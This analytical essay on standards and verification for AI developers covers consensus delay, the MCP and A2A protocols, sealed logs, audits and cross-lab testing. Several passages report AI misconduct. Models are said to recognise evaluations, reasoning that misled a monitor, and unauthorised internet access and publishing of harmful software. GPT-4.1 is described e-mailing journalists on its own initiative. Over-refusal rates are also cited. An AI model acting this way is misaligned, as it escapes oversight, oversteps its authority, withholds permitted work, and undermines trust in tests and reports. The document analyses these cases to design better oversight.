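In a standards committee that works by consensus, any important member can hold out. Farrell and Simcoe's 2009 paper models this as a war of attrition. Two firms each sponsor a proposal, each knows only the quality of its own, and they argue until one gives up. The firm with the better proposal holds out longer, so its proposal is adopted, but the delay hurts both firms.

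The delay grows with *vested interest*, *v* = (*W* − *L*)/*L*, where *W* and *L* are the winner's and the loser's shares of the benefit. If those shares are 3 and 2, *v* is 0.5. For many common distributions of quality, a neutral chair does best to let the argument continue while the average quality of the proposals still in contention is more than 1 + *v* times the lowest quality possible among them (1.5 times in this example), and then to pick at random. For an arbitrary convention, the proposals are about equally good, so the chair should pick at random immediately.

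The model assumes that firms hold out because their proposals are good. A large firm may instead hold out because it can withstand the delay, and Farrell and Simcoe acknowledge that small firms are often more eager to have any standard at all. Members may also distrust an openly random decision, so giving a neutral participant a tie-breaking vote is easier to introduce. Some bodies limit holdouts by voting. OASIS, a software consortium, lets two-thirds of its members approve a proposal if no more than a quarter object.

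The best data on delay come from *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe 2010), a study of drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force between 1993 and 2003. Standards took 774 days on average from first draft to agreement. Documents that the task force publishes without endorsing go through the same review but give firms little reason to disagree, and these took 595 days.

Simcoe used the unendorsed documents to separate delay caused by commercial conflict from ordinary delay. Each additional percentage point of private-sector participation in a committee added 7.8 days to the time needed to complete a standard. That share rose by about 30 points during the 1990s, which implies roughly eight extra months. The estimate depends on the unendorsed documents being free of commercial conflict, and the true effect would be larger if firms fought over those too.

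### What happened to MCP and A2A

Agent protocols have moved faster. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data, in November 2024. Google followed in April 2025 with Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets agents from different makers find each other and hand over tasks. Although the two protocols came from rival labs, they do different jobs, and A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) describes them as complementary layers. A2A's closer competitor was IBM's Agent Communication Protocol, which had merged into A2A by August 2025, according to AI Central's *Protocols in Production*.

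Google and Anthropic each gave up sole control of the protocol they had invented. Google donated A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, and Anthropic donated MCP to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation later that year. A2A joined MCP there in August 2026. By then OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon had all adopted MCP. Google's *Scaling AI Agent Infrastructure with the MCP Stateless updates* describes how MCP's design worked badly on Google's cloud and how Google helped found the working group that changed it.

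In the standards game, one firm moved first, the others followed, and a neutral owner made following easier. The case is encouraging for agreement on message formats but is much weaker evidence for agreement on safety values, since neither protocol specifies how cautious a system must be. The adoption figures also come from promoters. Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* (2026) counts supporting organisations, and an organisation can support a protocol that few of its agents use.

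### Versions, expiry dates and arbitrators

Changing a settled standard can break compatibility again. MCP's release of 28 July 2026 was incompatible with existing systems, according to TechTarget's *Stateless MCP seen as step forward for enterprise AI*. AI Central's *Growing Pains* notes that developers had ten weeks to test it. In November, the maintainers Delimarsky and Soria Parra (2026) announced in *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* that the protocol would have two releases a year and a release manager.

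Two releases a year is fast for a medical device, since a hospital that keeps an infusion pump for ten years would see 20. The new MCP puts the version number in every request, which is worth copying. A pump that receives a request in a version it doesn't support should refuse the order and alert a nurse. The agreement should specify how many years makers must support each version.

During a changeover, if a share *x* of systems has switched, 2*x*(1 − *x*) of encounters are between systems on different versions. This peaks at half of encounters, when half the systems have switched. Mixed versions do little harm with a message format, because systems can read both for a while. But a car can't follow two opposite rules about which car backs up, so every firm has to change such a rule at the same moment. Sweden made this kind of simultaneous change when it moved from driving on the left to driving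 on the right at 5 a.m. on 3 September 1967.

An expiry date on a temporary safety value forces firms to revisit it. At the Internet Engineering Task Force, a draft lapses after six months unless its authors revise it, which clears away abandoned proposals. For a safety value, the drafters also have to specify what applies after the date. Stalling benefits the more cautious firm if the cautious value stays in force, and the less cautious firm if each goes back to its own value. It is better to send the question on the expiry date to an arbitrator, who must decide within a fixed number of weeks, and to keep the cautious value only until then.

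When two firms disagree over a number in a standard, the arbitrator could be limited to choosing one side's final offer, as in salary disputes in American baseball. A firm that submitted an extreme figure would then be likely to lose, so both would have a reason to move towards the middle. The arbitrator would need the power to reject both offers if neither was safe. Disputes over what a standard meant at the time of an accident should go to a separate panel, named in advance, whose members did not draft the standard.

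### Developers outside the room

According to 李, some in the industry worry that SAFA could become a barrier to entry, especially for makers of open models. Excluded developers can also write their own rule, and the disagreement over standards then starts again between two blocs.

Some open standards bodies already have Chinese members. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) had 146 members in February, and Huawei and Lenovo were among the new ones. American export controls complicate cooperation with Chinese firms on standards, but in 2020 the US Commerce Department changed its rules so that American companies could share certain technology with Huawei in standards bodies. Message formats and contact details are a realistic place to start with Chinese developers, because they reveal little about a firm's models. Agreement on safety values may have to come through governments or through mutual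 recognition of test results.

Letting anyone take part does not give everyone equal influence. Farrell and Simcoe cite an estimate that a medium to large company spends $50,000 a year on each standards body it joins, which favours firms with something to sell. Simcoe found that proposals from academic and non-profit authors took three to six months longer even at the Internet Engineering Task Force, where anyone can submit a draft. Drafters can reduce the disadvantage by publishing the text for free, answering outsiders' comments in writing, and giving hospitals and cities votes. The American National Standards Institute's rules go further and bar any one interest group from holding a majority.

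Developers of open-weight models cannot control what happens after release. Even if a developer signs the agreement in good faith, someone else can remove the identification code and run the model on a rented server. The developer's signature would not bind the people who operate the model, so the agreement should let operators join in their own right. A hospital running an open model could then sign for its own systems, whether or not the model's developer has joined.

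## Checking compliance with limited inspection

Rivals that accept a rule need to know whether the others are following it, but proving compliance can endanger the party that provides the proof. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider this the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring has to make a state's arming transparent enough to assure its rivals, but not so transparent that it threatens the state's security. Sometimes no level of transparency does both, and the states keep arming even though both would gain from a deal.

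Coe and Vaynman trace the problem through the arms races between the world wars, the Cold War, and Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War. In Iraq, UN inspectors had to visit sensitive sites to find out whether the government had given up its banned weapons. American officials told reporters in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi security services. The Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control* describes the general danger that information gathered to check an agreement can also reveal other capabilities or targets.

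Inspections can expose secrets to a rival, but this risk is milder for AI developers than for hostile states. A competitor that reads a robotaxi firm's logs could learn its routes and copy its methods, but it won't use them to plan a military attack. Companies can also turn to courts and auditors that both sides trust, which hostile states usually lack. But AI models are harder to monitor than warships, which satellites can count, because a developer can replace a model overnight with no outward sign.

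The trade-off is harder for some rules than for others. Anyone with a sensor can measure the gap between two cars, but checking what a firm tests on its own servers requires access to them. Drafters can therefore avoid much of the problem by writing rules about behaviour that others can observe. Vaynman, in a 2026 book, finds that states which had relied on informal understandings hedge in uncertain times with lightly monitored agreements, while states that expected deception take a risk on intensive verification. Developers could likewise use light checks for coordination rules and reserve intrusive ones for rules that firms are tempted to break.

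### How much leaves the firm

The methods below are ordered by how much information leaves the firm, from least to most. The order is a rough judgment, since a badly designed test can reveal more than a careful audit.

| Method | What others see | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge or secure-hardware proof | The answer to one agreed question | That a record satisfies a rule | False or missing entries in the record |
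| Sealed log | Nothing until an incident, then the relevant entries | What the system recorded at the time | Events the system never recorded |
| Conformance test | Responses to test messages | Behaviour at the interface in the cases tested | Untested cases, and systems that recognise a test |
| Monitoring in the shared setting | Conduct that others could observe anyway | How the system behaves in real use | Causes, and breaches that nobody is placed to see |
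| Test by a rival | Responses to a competitor's own probes | Weaknesses the developer overlooked | Anything behind the interface |
| Outside auditor | Internal documents, staff and systems, seen only by the auditor | Whether the firm's controls work | Whatever the firm withholds |

### Tests at the interface

To test an infusion pump for conformance, a tester connects to it and sends it messages, without seeing any of its code. The agreement specifies the right response to each one:

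- The pump delivers a valid order.
- It refuses the same order once the credential has expired, and alerts a nurse.
- It holds an order that has passed only an automatic check until a doctor signs it.
- It refuses a message in a version it does not support, and alerts a nurse.

The tester should change the doses and times on every run, so that a maker cannot program the right answers to a known list.

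For years, Volkswagen cheated on a US emissions test whose procedure it knew in advance. Software in its diesel cars recognised the test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, and fully switched on the pollution controls only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by driving the cars with measuring equipment on board.

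An AI model may recognise a test without being designed to. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that each generation of models gets better at spotting invented data and staged obstacles. Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI found that models which often reasoned about the evaluation itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the scores remained somewhat useful for comparing models.

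Testers can reduce the problem by testing the systems that customers use, at unannounced times, with messages that look like ordinary traffic. A hospital could do this with a pump that isn't connected to a patient. Each certificate should also name the software version it covers. A firm that updates its software every week would have to repeat the test every week, which is practical only if the test runs automatically.

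### Watching systems in use

Rivals and public bodies can also measure conduct directly, as the researchers did with Volkswagen's cars. Suppose a city's cameras measure 10,000 of the gaps that one firm's robotaxis leave, and misread 1% of the legal gaps as too short. A fleet that always obeys the rule will trigger about 100 alarms, give or take 20, while one that leaves too short a gap 2% of the time will trigger about 298 if the cameras catch every breach.

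A single alarm doesn't prove cheating, because a third of the alarms against even the cheating fleet are false. But the total number of alarms leaves almost no doubt if the errors are independent. A badly calibrated camera repeats the same mistake, so it could make an honest fleet look guilty. The city should therefore use the same cameras to compare all the fleets and check any suspicious result with another kind of sensor.

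Firms could collect the same data with the sensors on their own cars, but each would then hold a record of its rivals' movements. They should send the measurements to a neutral party that reports only the number of short gaps.

### What a clean record proves

If a system breaks a rule with probability *p* each time, the chance of seeing no breach in *n* independent checks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a breach rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance of 3,000 clean checks is 5%. After 3,000 clean checks, the rate is therefore probably below 1 in 1,000, but a pump that handles 1,000 orders a day could still break the rule almost daily. In general, *n* clean checks put the rate below about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, so showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million clean checks. A tester can run that many on a pump's software, but no city can stage three million encounters between robotaxis.

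The checks must also be independent. If the tester sends 100 different orders 30 times each, and the pump always treats the same order in the same way, only 100 of the checks are independent. The rate could then be as high as 3%.

Clean records from real use have the same weakness, and breaches can also go unnoticed. The *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, relied partly on weeks of deployment without major incidents. The strength of this evidence depends on how many chances the model had to do harm and whether anyone would have noticed. In the Anthropic incidents of 2026, two of the affected organisations noticed nothing until Anthropic told them.

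Random sampling of logs works poorly when breaches are rare. Anthropic found six affected runs among 141,006. An auditor who drew 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six.

| Runs sampled | Chance of including at least one of the six | Chance of including one particular run |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4% | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 36% | 7% |
| 55,000 | 95% | 39% |

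The last column matters because some breaches are more severe than others. An auditor who read 55,000 runs would probably still have missed the one run in which a model published harmful software.

A targeted search can find more breaches than a random sample of the same size. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. If the scan caught every breach, a flagged transcript was 52 times as likely to contain one as a transcript drawn at random from the whole set.

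But a filter can also miss breaches. Anthropic's July search used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set containing a fourth incident, which brought the total to seven runs. Staff found that set in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR. An auditor can estimate what share of breaches a filter misses by planting invented ones in the logs. If the search finds 45 of 50 planted breaches, it probably misses about one real breach in ten, as long as the planted ones resemble the real ones.

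Interpreting a breach correctly is also harder than finding it. After re-running parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, Anthropic revised its July verdict of an operational failure and concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning and recklessness. It also concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. A new monitor that reads models' reasoning would have missed the worst case, because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor too. Compliance checks should therefore rely mainly on what a system did and treat its stated reasons as secondary evidence.

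### How a sealed log works

A log is more convincing if its owner cannot secretly rewrite it after an accident. A *sealed log* stays with the operator, but a neutral registry holds cryptographic fingerprints of it. A fingerprint is a short string computed from data. Changing the data changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find different data that produce the same one.

1. For each action, the system writes an entry with the time, what it did and on whose authority. It adds a long random number, because otherwise someone could guess a short entry and confirm the guess from its fingerprint.
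2. The system computes a fingerprint from the entry and the previous fingerprint together. Each fingerprint therefore depends on every entry before it.
3. Once a minute, the operator sends the latest fingerprint to the registry, which stores it with the time and returns a signed receipt. A day of these fingerprints takes up about 46 kilobytes.
4. The operator keeps the log for an agreed period, such as two years, and shows it to nobody.
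5. After an agreed trigger, such as a collision or a break-in, a neutral examiner asks for the entries from the minutes that matter.
6. The examiner starts from the last fingerprint the registry received before those minutes and recomputes the chain. If the result matches the next fingerprint in the registry, nobody has changed, removed or inserted an entry since the operator sealed it.

Operators can also arrange the fingerprints in a tree, so that the examiner can check one entry out of a million using about 20 other fingerprints, without seeing the other entries. Browser makers adopted such logs for the certificates that authenticate websites after intruders at the Dutch company DigiNotar issued false ones in 2011. Those logs are public from the start, while a safety agreement would keep the entries confidential.

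A sealed entry can still be false. A dishonest firm could record a false dose, alter an entry in the minute before it sends the fingerprint, or leave a system out of the log. The recorder should therefore be placed where the AI system cannot alter it, such as at a network gateway.

Comparing two firms' logs is another safeguard. In the infusion-pump case, the prescribing agent's log and the pump's log should contain the same order. If the pump's log has an order that the agent's log lacks, one log is wrong, and the two makers would have to collude to hide the error. Operators should also seal a list of all their logs. Such a list might have exposed the gap in Anthropic's July search sooner, because reviewers would have known how many transcripts to expect.

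### Proofs that keep the log closed

A firm can sometimes answer a question about a log without revealing the log, by using a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Suppose a rival wants to know whether any robotaxi in the firm's fleet left less than the minimum gap on 3 May. The firm runs an agreed program on its sealed log, which is identified by a cryptographic fingerprint, and produces a proof that the program outputs "no" for the log with that fingerprint. The rival can check the proof quickly and learns nothing about routes or speeds.

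Making the proof often takes thousands of times as much computation as the calculation it covers. That is tolerable for comparing logged numbers with a limit, but it is a much bigger obstacle to showing that a particular AI model produced a particular output. A system published in 2024 needed up to 15 minutes to prove a single run of a language model with 13 billion parameters, and the best models are far larger.

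Secure hardware costs much less. Some processors can run a program in a protected area of memory and sign a statement identifying the program and its result. Everyone has to trust the chip's maker, and the protection depends on nobody tampering with the machine. In 2025, researchers extracted keys from such processors using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The firm under inspection normally owns the machine and so has the best opportunity to tamper with it, which is a good reason to run the check in a neutral party's building.

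Both methods are only as reliable as the log, since a valid proof about false entries doesn't show what happened on the street. They are most useful for routine checks of compliance that outsiders can't observe, when the checks are too frequent for an auditor to do by hand.

### Outside auditors

Checking whether a firm follows rules about its internal conduct usually requires someone with inside access. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had begun giving METR employee-level access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question, but it cannot veto METR's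 findings on risks, incidents and practices. Other evaluators get less, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs approval to publish.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Independent evaluators see that material and publish their conclusions. Rivals can then learn the results without seeing the sensitive material, but they have to trust the evaluators and the terms under which the evaluators work.

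METR's October review of Anthropic's August risk report shows how much can depend on material outsiders never see. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older and narrower terms. They relied only on the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it did neither. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, as Anthropic claimed, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

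Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A rival that read only the public version would have been more reassured, even if every sentence in it was accurate. An agreement between developers should therefore require the auditor to state whether the withheld material weakens the public conclusion.

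METR's newer terms partly address this problem. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR had much deeper access and the right to disclose whether any finding depended significantly on redacted information. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In a companion report, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk, so readers know that something important is missing but still can't check it.

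Independence is the other difficulty, since Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. Reuters reported, according to NDTV, that both had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested what happens when firms lose that choice, in an experiment with pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Auditors whom factories chose and paid reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates in smoke, although 59% actually did. Other auditors were assigned at random, paid from a central fund and subject to surprise rechecks. They were 80% less likely to falsely pass a plant, and the plants they audited cut pollution.

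AI models are harder to measure than smokestacks, and few organisations can audit a frontier lab, so there would be few auditors to assign at random. But a central fund and occasional rechecks don't require many auditors. Members of an agreement could pay into such a fund, as could the signatories of the White House Accord, who have promised to hire auditors.

Competitors could also share one auditor. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit, assess the risk from AI agents used inside their companies for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. A common auditor can apply one standard to all of them, but it also learns their secrets, so it should share findings about safety and nothing about products. Companies can also refuse a voluntary audit. *Trust but Verify*, by Singer and colleagues, describes a public alternative in California's SB 53, which lets companies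 design and disclose their own safety practices while government bodies verify the claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

### When rivals test each other

A competitor has the expertise to find flaws in a developer's models and a motive to look hard for them. In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) reports Anthropic's half. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and ran the same tests on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 for comparison. Each company relaxed some of the external safety filters on its models so that the other could complete the tests.

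An AI agent built on Claude did most of the work, playing users and staging situations from 250 starting prompts. It held about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns with each model and another 250 of 80 turns. A Claude model then scored the behaviour, normally without being told which model it was judging. In one invented scenario, GPT-4.1 controlled a city's water supply during a drought and found that luxury hotels were getting far more water per person than slums. When executives moved to restore the old allocation, the model e-mailed journalists on its own initiative.

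No model from either company was egregiously misaligned. OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's best models on most tests, although it wrongly refused about 4% of the extreme requests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily with harmful requests, and every model except o3 flattered users to some degree. OpenAI (2025) published its results in parallel, including a test of factual accuracy in which Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions.

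These results support only loose comparisons between models. Anthropic's researchers could not see the private reasoning of OpenAI's models, their tools did not work with o3-pro, and they knew their own models better. They avoided precise comparisons and warned that the absolute scores mean little, because they depend on a fairly arbitrary set of prompts. One of the tested models also served as the judge. An agreement could have the other firm's model, or a neutral one, score the same conversations.

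The tests covered models one at a time, which is a bigger gap for rivals in a shared setting. They did not cover ChatGPT or Claude as products, or put the two companies' agents together on one task. A test for the hospital case would connect one firm's prescribing agent to another firm's pump and look for orders that the two interpret differently.

Cross-testing also depends on good relations. In August 2025, before the results came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude models for allegedly breaking the terms of use, though Anthropic said that access for safety testing would continue. An agreement should guarantee that access in writing, so that a commercial dispute cannot end the tests. The companies also exchanged results before publication, which gave each a chance to correct misunderstandings.

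The plans made in 2026 rely more on outside evaluators than on competitors. In October, Anthropic was in early discussions with several more organisations, including Hugging Face. An agreement would let Hugging Face, which another lab's agents had attacked, examine a lab. Neither those discussions nor the plan for SAFA commits rival labs to test their agents against one another.

### Responses to a breach

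A response should need more proof the more harm it would do to an innocent firm.

| Response | Effect | Proof needed |
|---|---|---|
| Query | The firm must explain an event by a deadline | One unexplained observation |
| Correction | The firm must fix the fault and pass a new test | A failure that testers can repeat, or a clear pattern in monitoring |
| Suspension | The firm temporarily loses shared data or priority | Strong signs of continuing danger, with a review within days |
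| Expulsion | The firm loses its membership | A serious or repeated breach, found by a neutral panel after a hearing, with an outside appeal |
| Public notice | Customers and the public learn of the breach | A finding that the firm has had a chance to answer |
| Liability | The firm pays those it harmed | Evidence that satisfies a court, including evidence that the breach caused the harm |

A conformance test is enough evidence for a correction because anyone can repeat it. Monitoring can show that a fleet shortens its gaps but not why it does so, which makes it better grounds for a correction or a short suspension than for an accusation of bad faith. The panel or court will usually need the opened log to decide on expulsion or liability. Public notice can come earlier if it reports only what the evidence shows, such as that a pump accepted expired orders in 12 of 200 tests.

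A firm could try to avoid the heavier responses by losing its log. The agreement should therefore make a missing or mismatched log a breach by itself. Financial regulators already treat missing records this way. In September 2022, the SEC fined 16 Wall Street firms a total of more than $1.1 billion because staff had discussed business on personal phones and the firms had not preserved the messages. The SEC did not have to prove that the messages hid more serious misconduct.

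The fine needed to deter cheating depends on the chance of detection. If trimming its gaps saves a firm $100,000 a year and the chance of detection is 4% a year, the fine has to exceed $2.5 million. If 1% of honest firms are wrongly found guilty each year, each honest firm then faces an expected cost of $25,000 a year. With a 50% chance of detection, a fine of just over $200,000 is enough, and the expected cost to an honest firm falls to about $2,000 a year. Better monitoring therefore protects honest members as well as catching cheats, and firms may be more willing to join if penalties are smaller, even though cheats are more likely to face them.

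If a robotaxi firm is expelled from a voluntary safety body, its cars can keep driving on public streets without having to follow the body's rules. FINRA avoids this problem because the law bars most expelled brokers from dealing with the public, but a voluntary body has no such legal backing. Members should first withdraw privileges, such as access to the findings from pooled incident reports, and leave the firm's safety duties and the contact line in place. A city that licenses robotaxis could also make those duties a condition of the licence, which would bind the firm whether or not it remained a member.
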